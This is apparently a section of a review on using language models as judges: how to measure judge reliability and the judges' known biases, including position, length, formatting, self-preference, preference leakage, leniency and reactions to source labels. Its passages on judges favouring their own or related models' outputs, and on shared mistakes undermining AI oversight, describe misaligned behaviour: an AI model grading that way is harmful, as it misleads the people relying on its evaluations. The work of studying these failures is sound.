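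A reference does not always make grading easier. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a program can look for a loop more easily than it can decide whether a large network has the same structure as a reference network. More importantly, answer matching works best on questions with one correct answer, while judges are used mainly because much useful work has no such answer. Rubrics partly solve this problem. An expert cannot write out every good research report in advance, but can list facts that a good report should contain, and the judge can check for each of them.

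### Objections and replies

A judge may be unable to assess work that it could not do itself, and it can fail even on work that it could do. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers to each of ten mathematics questions, in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. In one problem, a customer bought books for $100, $90 and $90, and one answer gave the total as $295. GPT-4 listed the three amounts correctly, wrote that they added up to $295 and declared that answer correct, although it got $280 when it solved the problem separately. Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem before judging reduced the failures to 6, and giving it its own separate answer as a reference reduced them to 3.

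GPT-4's separate answer helped only because GPT-4 could solve most of the problems. For harder work, the reference or rubric has to come from someone who knows more than the judge. Tools can also help. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the judge can act in the agent's working environment to verify the result instead of relying on the agent's description. If nobody can write the criteria and no test can establish the result, neither remedy works, and nobody can check the judge's verdict.

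A second worry is that a judge will mistake fluent prose for good work. *BenGER* (2026) offers some evidence of this on German law problems. The judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the human average. But when its grades were compared with an expert's, it passed a statistical test for replacing a human grader on solutions written by people and failed on those written by models, where its correlation with human grades for the correctness of the result fell from 0.76 to 0.62. Polished writing could have hidden errors in the models' solutions, but the study had too few reviewers to settle this and did not vary style separately.

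A judge's apparent preference for polish is partly legitimate. GDPval's experts rejected GPT-5's outputs mainly for formatting errors, and a client might do the same. When style should not count, narrow criteria give a judge less room to reward it. In *BenGER*, the judge agreed most with people on qualities with structured criteria and least on presentation and form.

Some work also has more than one defensible rating, so a single verdict can make a matter of opinion look like a fact. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over borderline ones. Differences in individual physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so choosing different physicians would not have removed much of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context,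 while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better questions might therefore remove some disagreement, but ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

Using several judges can help identify contestable cases. The three models in *FinResearchBench II* disagreed on 616 of 4,052 rubric items, and the three human experts also disagreed on 60% of those. An evaluator could send such items to people, or report the split instead of forcing a single verdict.

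## How judge reliability is measured

Most comparisons of judges with people report raw agreement, the percentage of items on which both give the same verdict. This figure depends on how often each verdict occurs. If people pass 90% of a chatbot's replies, a judge that passes every reply agrees with them 90% of the time, although it does not distinguish good replies from bad ones.

### Cohen's kappa

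Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two graders after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each grader kept the same overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. The table applies kappa to two invented sets of 200 replies, each graded by a person and an AI judge.

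| | Balanced set | Mostly good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 165 |
| Both fail | 85 | 5 |
| Only the person passes | 15 | 15 |
| Only the judge passes | 15 | 15 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Raw agreement is the same in both sets, but the judge caught 85 of the 100 bad replies in the first and only 5 of the 20 in the second.

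Kappa does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, and its basic form treats a rating of 4 instead of 5 as just as wrong as a rating of 1 instead of 5. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle ordered scales and more than two graders. Kappa is also uninformative when every correct label is the same. This can happen with RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs that each contain a chosen and a rejected answer, because the standard software always puts the chosen answer first. Unless the order is randomised, observed and chance agreement both equal the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer, so kappa is 0 even for a judge that is right 99% of the time.

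### Repeating a verdict and swapping the answers

Test-retest reliability measures how well a judge agrees with itself when it grades the same items again. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which its verdict changes when the two answers swap places.

A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still be unreliable. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdicts on every rerun. But if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, the judge is right half of the time and its kappa is 0. Its flip rate is 100%, because swapping the order of the answers always changes which one it picks.

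The swap test does not detect biases that are unrelated to the order of the answers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never change its verdict when the order was swapped, even if the longer answer was worse. The test does give a minimum error rate when only one answer in each pair is correct, since two conflicting verdicts cannot both be right. A judge that changes its verdict on 38% of such pairs must be wrong in at least 19% of its verdicts.

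Feng and colleagues also tested whether a judge's preferences were consistent with each other. If a judge prefers answer A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Each question had six answers, and the judge compared every pair in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about one verdict per question would have had to change to produce a consistent ranking when the answers came from six different models, and about four when they all came from one model. Across 13 judges, those with fewer contradictions also tended to make fewer errors on questions with known labels (rank correlation 0.88).

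### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of these measures. It covers about 541,000 judgments by 21 models from nine providers, collected in 118 runs at temperature 0. The judges graded 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred. They also graded RewardBench, in random order, and JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and its labels record which answer is objectively correct. The table shows seven of the judges, with their rank by kappa in brackets.

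| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
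| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 0.679 (19) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench.

Some of this movement is probably noise, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are so close. The ten judges ranked fifth to fourteenth are within 0.028 of each other. The standard error of a single kappa would be about 0.015 if all 2,391 pairs were independent, and it is probably larger because the pairs come from only 80 questions. But Llama's kappa on JudgeBench is too low to be noise, so a judge can agree with people about which answers are better and still be unable to tell which of two proofs is correct.

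Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on MT-Bench and JudgeBench and swapped the order of the answers. They report test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Test-retest, JudgeBench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
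| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 | 0.944 | 9.9% | 0.913 | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on both benchmarks, but it had one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench (0.289) and a strong position bias. The flip rate is a much better guide to a judge's quality than repeatability. Across the 17 judges on JudgeBench, a low flip rate has a rank correlation of 0.89 with a high kappa, compared with only 0.37 for test-retest reliability.

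All three benchmarks are in English, and every judge used a single prompt template. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering, so the results may understate how well those models judge in ordinary use. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was more consistent at higher reasoning settings.

### The gap between raw agreement and kappa

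On MT-Bench, kappa is 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge (counting a kappa of 0.01 as one point). Norman and colleagues present this gap as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability, and equate 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48. The arithmetic does not work if both figures cover the same items. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. With three labels (first answer, second answer and tie), chance agreement is one third and kappa is even higher:

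(0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

Agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.48 only if chance agreement is 71%, which would require one label to be far more common than the others. But Norman and colleagues describe the labels as balanced.

The two figures probably cover different items. Norman and colleagues leave out the pairs that people called ties when they calculate raw agreement, but their kappa apparently includes those pairs. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies that agreement on all the pairs was

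0.33 + 0.48 × 0.67 ≈ 0.65

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human judges 66% of the time when ties were included and 85% when they were excluded. These figures correspond to kappas, which correct for chance agreement, of about 0.49 and 0.70.

About 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48 come from adding the tied pairs, and 17 come from correcting for chance. On the pairs where people had a preference, the 21 judges would have kappas of roughly 0.58 to 0.70. A judge that always picks a winner gets every tied pair wrong, so the lower figures are still relevant when ties matter, for example when a company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot is any better than the old one.

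A kappa near 0.48 is also about as high as people reach with each other on MT-Bench. In Zheng and colleagues' study, two people agreed on 63% of pairs of answers with ties included, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. Low agreement among people may be one reason MT-Bench separates strong judges so poorly.

The average gap between accuracy and kappa was smaller on the other benchmarks, at 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the mix of labels, but higher accuracy explains most of the difference. With two balanced labels, kappa equals 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the judge's accuracy, so the gap is 1 − pₒ, the judge's error rate. The average error rates were close to the gaps, at about 21% on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench.

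### How much verdicts vary by chance

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much AI judges' verdicts vary between runs. Two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict for that pair.

The 13.6% average understates how often two runs disagree. If 14% of verdicts on a pair go against the majority and only two verdicts are possible, two separate runs will disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The rate also varied widely between pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20% for each judge. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so ordinary comparisons should vary less. The order of the answers changed at random between runs, so the 13.6% includes the effect of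 position as well as chance.

At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, while a majority vote of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. On the less stable pairs, the majority vote needed 15 runs to reach 90% agreement.

Running the judge more times brings the result closer to the judge's usual verdict, which may still be wrong. The two judges' usual verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 pairs, and rewording the prompt changed the usual verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

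Scores also varied when the judges rated answers separately from 1 to 10. Repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so a single rating of each could easily have put the wrong one ahead. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) had already warned against relying on one run, after finding low reliability across repeated runs on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, despite high accuracy.

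### Testing a judge with edited answers

Another way to test a judge is to edit an answer and see whether the verdict changes when it should. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that automates this. One test rewrites a good answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric, which should change the verdict. Other tests add blank lines or spaces, paraphrase the answer, or change its length without changing its content, and the verdict should stay the same. The tool can also edit the log of an agent's work. A person can review each edit before the judge sees it.

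Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four judges and four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks included tests that changed only the layout, and on two of them the judges had their lowest average scores on these tests. Of 16 agent logs edited to contain a violation, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 14 correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 correctly. Of 16 logs edited to satisfy the rubric, Opus judged 15 correctly and Gemini 12.

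These samples are too small to rank the judges. The other benchmarks used about ten items per test, so one changed verdict moves a score by about 10 percentage points. The judges looked worst on student essays, partly because the test required an exact match on a scale from 1 to 6. Gemini matched 40% of the expected scores on paraphrased essays, but its average error was 0.34 points on essays written to represent each score level. A test like this is more useful for finding a judge's weaknesses before using that judge than for ranking judges.

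### Problems with the human standard

Kappa and raw agreement both treat the human label as correct. When people disagree with each other, a low kappa may be due to inconsistent labels as much as to a poor judge. Yagubyan cites a survey in which people rating generated text on subjective qualities had kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 with each other, so a judge with a kappa of 0.5 could be poor at one task and as good as a person at another. Even when people agree, they may prefer a wrong answer, as the different rankings on MT-Bench and JudgeBench suggest.

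Some items have more than one reasonable rating. A reader may think a sarcastic comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic, but most rating tasks allow only one choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that forcing a single choice can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong judge, because people and models may choose differently in such cases.

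Suppose people rate 100 comments as "toxic" or "not toxic". For 30 of the comments, they consider both ratings reasonable but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. Judge X rates those 30 as toxic and gets the other 70 right. Judge Y rates the 30 as not toxic but gets 20 of the others wrong. Y has higher raw agreement with the people's choices, 80% against 70%, although X never gave an unreasonable rating and Y gave 20.

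Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters mark every rating they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen this way. Simulations in an early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest two cheaper improvements. Collecting three human ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the measure of agreement. Adding a "maybe" option for cases where both ratings were reasonable made one rating per item about as useful as three without it.

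### What a validation set should contain

Judges' rankings vary so much between benchmarks that a good result on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will suit a new task. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. An evaluator also needs a validation set, a sample of outputs from the new task that people have graded. It should include outputs from the strongest models under test and pairs of similar quality, since those are the hardest to judge.

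A validation set needs plenty of bad outputs. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, reports that most of the 14 models tested as checkers of feedback on faulty Python programs accepted almost all of it, right or wrong. If a set has only 10 bad outputs and the judge catches 7, the 95% interval for its catch rate is 40% to 89%, compared with 60% to 78% if it catches 70 out of 100. Adding bad outputs on purpose changes both raw agreement and kappa, so the evaluator should also report separately how many good outputs the judge passes and how many bad ones it rejects.

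Several qualified people should rate at least some of the items, and they can mark more than one rating as reasonable. Their agreement with each other provides a baseline for the judge's kappa. The judge should then grade every pair in both orders and at least three times, along with some edited copies like those in RAND's tool. The saved results should show whether the program read each verdict correctly or substituted a default. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts this as part of a judge's reliability.

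Expert labels are expensive, so the choice of items to label matters. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) first has several other models grade all the items. It then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one where the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this method estimated the judge's agreement with people with 18.7% less error on average than a random subset did, and it needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. The method depends on the other models being a good guide to which subsets are typical, and it may fail on tasks where models agree with each other but not with people.

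## The known biases of LLM judges

A judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but a bias does not, because it consistently shifts the judge's verdicts in one direction. Researchers usually look for a bias by changing a feature that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and checking whether the verdicts change.

### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When each pair of answers appears in both orders, an unbiased judge that always names a winner picks the first answer half the time.

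Early LLM judges often changed their verdicts when the answers were presented in a different order. Norman and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 with flip rates of 25% to 50%. In their own tests on MT-Bench, the share of cases in which a judge chose the first answer differed from 0.5 by between 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B). Small and cheap models generally deviated the most. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, deviated by 0.125.

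A judge may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, so order can affect its verdicts even when the deviation is near zero. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on pairs of English answers. The better answer won only 7 percentage points more often when it came first, but the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of the pairs.

The largest deviations may also be overstated. If a judge always picks a winner, a deviation of 0.192 means it changed its verdict on at least 38% of pairs, but Qwen 3 8B's flip rate on MT-Bench was 18.9%. One possible explanation is that Norman and colleagues counted ties as choices against the first answer, which would move the share away from one half without any position bias.

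*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible in current models. Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical answers, and the win rates of the first and second answers differed by at most 4 points. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the second-largest deviation in Norman and colleagues' study. However, identical answers are an easy test because the judge can see that they match and declare a tie. Soumik also had ordinary MT-Bench pairs judged in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. Claude Sonnet 4's tie rate was 32.8%. Order therefore still seems to matter when two different answers are close in quality.

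### Length

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with research from 2023 that attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to verbosity bias. They recommend that evaluators give the bias less attention in standard pairwise comparisons, but they do not claim that it has disappeared under other rubrics.

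A correlation this small is weak evidence that length has no effect. In ordinary answers, length and quality vary together. If the longer answers in a sample are worse, a judge that rewards length may offset the marks they lose for quality, leaving a correlation close to zero. The correlations are also smaller than chance would usually produce. With 2,391 pairs and no real relationship, a typical chance correlation is about 1/√2391, or 0.02, but 17 of the 21 judges had correlations below 0.005. The judges graded the same pairs, so they share much of their chance error, but values this low are still a reason to check the calculation.

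Soumik changed the length directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, adding elaboration but no new facts. The correct verdict on each pair was a tie, and the score is

share of pairs where the judge prefers the longer answer − share where it prefers the shorter one

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the judge shows no overall preference. All five of Soumik's judges also appear in Norman and colleagues' study.

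| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

With 50 pairs, a score has a standard error of up to 0.14, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no bias, but those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are not. Some of the preference may be reasonable, since elaboration can make an answer easier to follow. But two judges with almost no correlation on ordinary answers clearly preferred longer ones when the facts stayed the same.

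The judges also favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

More recent judges still rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, after controlling for the question, the judge, the answer's position and the model that wrote it. This doesn't show that length caused the gain, and part of the gain is probably deserved because completeness was one of the grading criteria. Ansari and colleagues also cite a result that is much harder to defend, from an experiment in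 which long medical answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

LLM judges seem to do better when they reason before giving a verdict. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair. Qwen 3 4B scored 73.9% for consistency without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off or limited it, so reasoning cannot explain their low correlations.

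### Style and formatting

Style bias is a preference for how an answer is presented, separate from its content. Soumik tested one form of it by pairing plain prose answers with versions of the same content in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. The markdown version came first in all the original pairs, so Soumik added pairs in the opposite order and averaged over both orders.

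The score works the same way as the one for length. For example, a judge that chose markdown in 84% of pairs, chose plain prose in 8% and called the rest ties would score 0.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. These scores come from pairs that differ only in formatting, so they don't measure how often markdown would beat a better answer in plain prose.

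People may also find formatted text easier to read, which would make a preference for it partly legitimate. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the human figure runs from about 39% to 73%. The judge at 73% might be no more biased than people are, but the one at 97% is almost certainly more biased. The study did not test other features of style, such as tone or the use of tables alone.

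### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better.

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare news summaries and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that early tests of this kind did not separate self-preference from the quality of the answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments, an independent estimate of quality. Roytburg and colleagues say these gold judgments come from a panel of other models, so they can contain mistakes too.

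Another solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues compared the place that a model gave its own answer with the average place that the other seven judges gave the same answer:

self-preference = average place from the other judges − place from the answer's own model

A positive result means the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other models did. The models did not know who wrote each answer. The average places in the table were calculated from the published win rates and rankings.

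| Model | Own answer's win rate | Place it gave itself | Place from the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
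| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The win rate, or how often a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's, is a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges also ranked it highest overall. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below their competitors', but still placed themselves higher than the other judges did.

The other judges already ranked Opus second on average, so Opus could rank itself at most about 1.0 place higher than they did. Its self-preference of 0.97 places is close to that maximum. Gemini 3.7 Flash had more room to move up, so the difference in places does not show that Opus is less biased than Gemini.

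Raw scores can be misleading too. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. But it was a strict judge in general, and it still put its own answers near the top when it had to rank them all.

On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Removing the rubric made little difference. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions, so the models were probably responding to features of the text. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was between 0.5 and 0.6 places. This method treats the other judges' opinion as the standard, and the study has no completed review by physicians. A model with better medical judgement than the others could therefore also look biased, but that can hardly explain why all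 eight models ranked their own answers higher.

### Self-preference and poor judging

Knowing the correct answer still leaves another explanation. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, and may then vote for its own by mistake. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this in three steps:

1. They selected questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer.
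2. They replaced that answer with one from another model that had also lost to the reference, and measured the judge's vote again.
3. They subtracted the second figure from the first. Any excess is a preference for the judge's own work.

On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more often than for other models'. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 test with news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries.

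Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way exceeded this baseline. The usual measure counts every vote for the judge's own wrong answer, so even a judge that chooses at random scores 50%. The result shows mainly that this measure was poor. Ansari and colleagues had already compared each judge with others, so the result does not imply that 90% of their effect is also error. Roytburg and colleagues also tested older models, and the excess over the baseline was often largest for the bigger ones.

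Precise criteria do not remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a reply contained commas or whether code passed a particular test. They then looked at the criteria that an output had failed and calculated

ratio = share the judge wrongly passed in its own outputs / share it wrongly passed in unrelated models' outputs

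A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, although the excess was statistically significant for only two. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 judged better than its ratio suggests. It gave the correct verdict on 97% of the tests, and a judge that almost never passes other models' failures can get a high ratio by passing a modest number of its own. GPT-5's failures might also have been harder to spot, but when Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how hard they were to judge, its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups that contained such failures.

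On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, researchers compared each judge's scores with those of a five-model panel and adjusted for the judge's average strictness. Gemma 3 4B overrated its own responses by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale and GPT-5 by 4.6, while Llama 4 Maverick did not overrate its own. A 4.6-point difference would be enough to reorder closely matched models.

### Related models and shared errors

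A judge may also favour a model that learned from its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

The preference leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50%. GPT-4o's rate would exceed that by 10 percentage points, which is 20% of the average. The final score averages this percentage over both students in a pair.

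For student models based on Mistral-7B, the preference leakage score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and about zero with GPT-4o and Llama. Preference leakage is therefore common but not universal. It was also weaker when the judge was more distantly related to the model that produced the training data.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
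|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers when asked. But a small classifier trained to do this identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had clearly picked up recognisable styles. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove these styles reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect. Much of this bias may therefore be a preference for a familiar style. That would make it hard to avoid, since developers rarely disclose which models' outputs they trained on.

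Another possible cause is that the judge and the model under test make the same mistakes. A model that overlooks a special case when writing a program may overlook it again when grading the program, and so may any model that learned the same habits. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between models' mistakes and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. It also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Choosing a judge from a different company may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

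### Leniency

LLM judges can be lenient, accepting work they should reject. In AICET's study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. People had checked the feedback from six of the models. The judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching errors, rejecting 53.5% of the incorrect feedback, but it also accepted the smallest share of the correct feedback, 83.8%. A model's rank on public leaderboards poorly predicted how well it caught errors.

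Leniency raises every score, but it raises low scores most. If a judge accepts 96% of correct outputs and 75% of incorrect ones, a model that is right a fraction q of the time gets a measured score of

0.96q + 0.75(1 − q)

A model that is right 90% of the time scores 93.9%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 87.6%. The better model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 6.3. Chance can then reverse the ranking of models that accurate grading would easily separate.

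These figures come from one task and from models available in 2025. Judges in other studies, including *BLUEX v2* and the study by Chandak and colleagues, also erred mainly by accepting wrong answers.

### Labels about the source

A judge may react to information about who wrote an answer, or when. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels, such as "written by a human author", to 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and then swapped the labels. The table shows how many points the labels shifted the choices between stories for four of the six judges. A positive number means the judge favoured the first label.

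| Labels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | 16 | 9 | 71 | 14 |
| Human or language model | 16 | 7 | 25 | 11 |
| Educated or uneducated author | 8 | 19 | 65 | 46 |
| Old or young author | 8 | 7 | 29 | 15 |
| Male or female author | −2 | 1 | −6 | −2 |
| Black or white author | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The effects of date, education and age were consistent in direction and sometimes very large. The effects of the gender and ethnicity labels were small and, with so few pairs, could be due to chance. The label "expert" also helped on factual questions, where GPT-4o favoured it over "unknown source" by 18 points, compared with 7 for "human".

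The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels. For the four judges in the table, no label appeared in more than 5.5% of the explanations about stories. On factual questions, by contrast, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but the label shifted its choices by only 3 points. An evaluator therefore cannot detect this bias by reading the explanations.

These are older models, and the swaps compare opposite labels, which is where an effect is easiest to find. When Jayarao and colleagues added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, Qwen 3 4B without reasoning had a consistency of 86.6%. As a control, they instead added an irrelevant sentence, for example about volunteering at an animal shelter, and its consistency was 89.2%. Much of the apparent effect of majority opinion could therefore be a reaction to any extra text, or ordinary variation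 between runs.

Evaluators can remove labels from a prompt, but the answer itself may contain claims about its author or sources. More generally, people and models can write text to win undeserved marks.

### Language

Most studies of judges use English. To test whether a judge becomes less reliable in other languages, KC took good answers and damaged them by cutting off the ending, shuffling the sentences, changing numbers, removing names or adding repeated sentences. The original is better than the damaged version by construction, so the test needs no human labels.

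| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% |

KC combines these measures into one reliability score, which is 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. KC describes the gap as 23 points, but it is 16.4 points, or 23% of the Hindi score.

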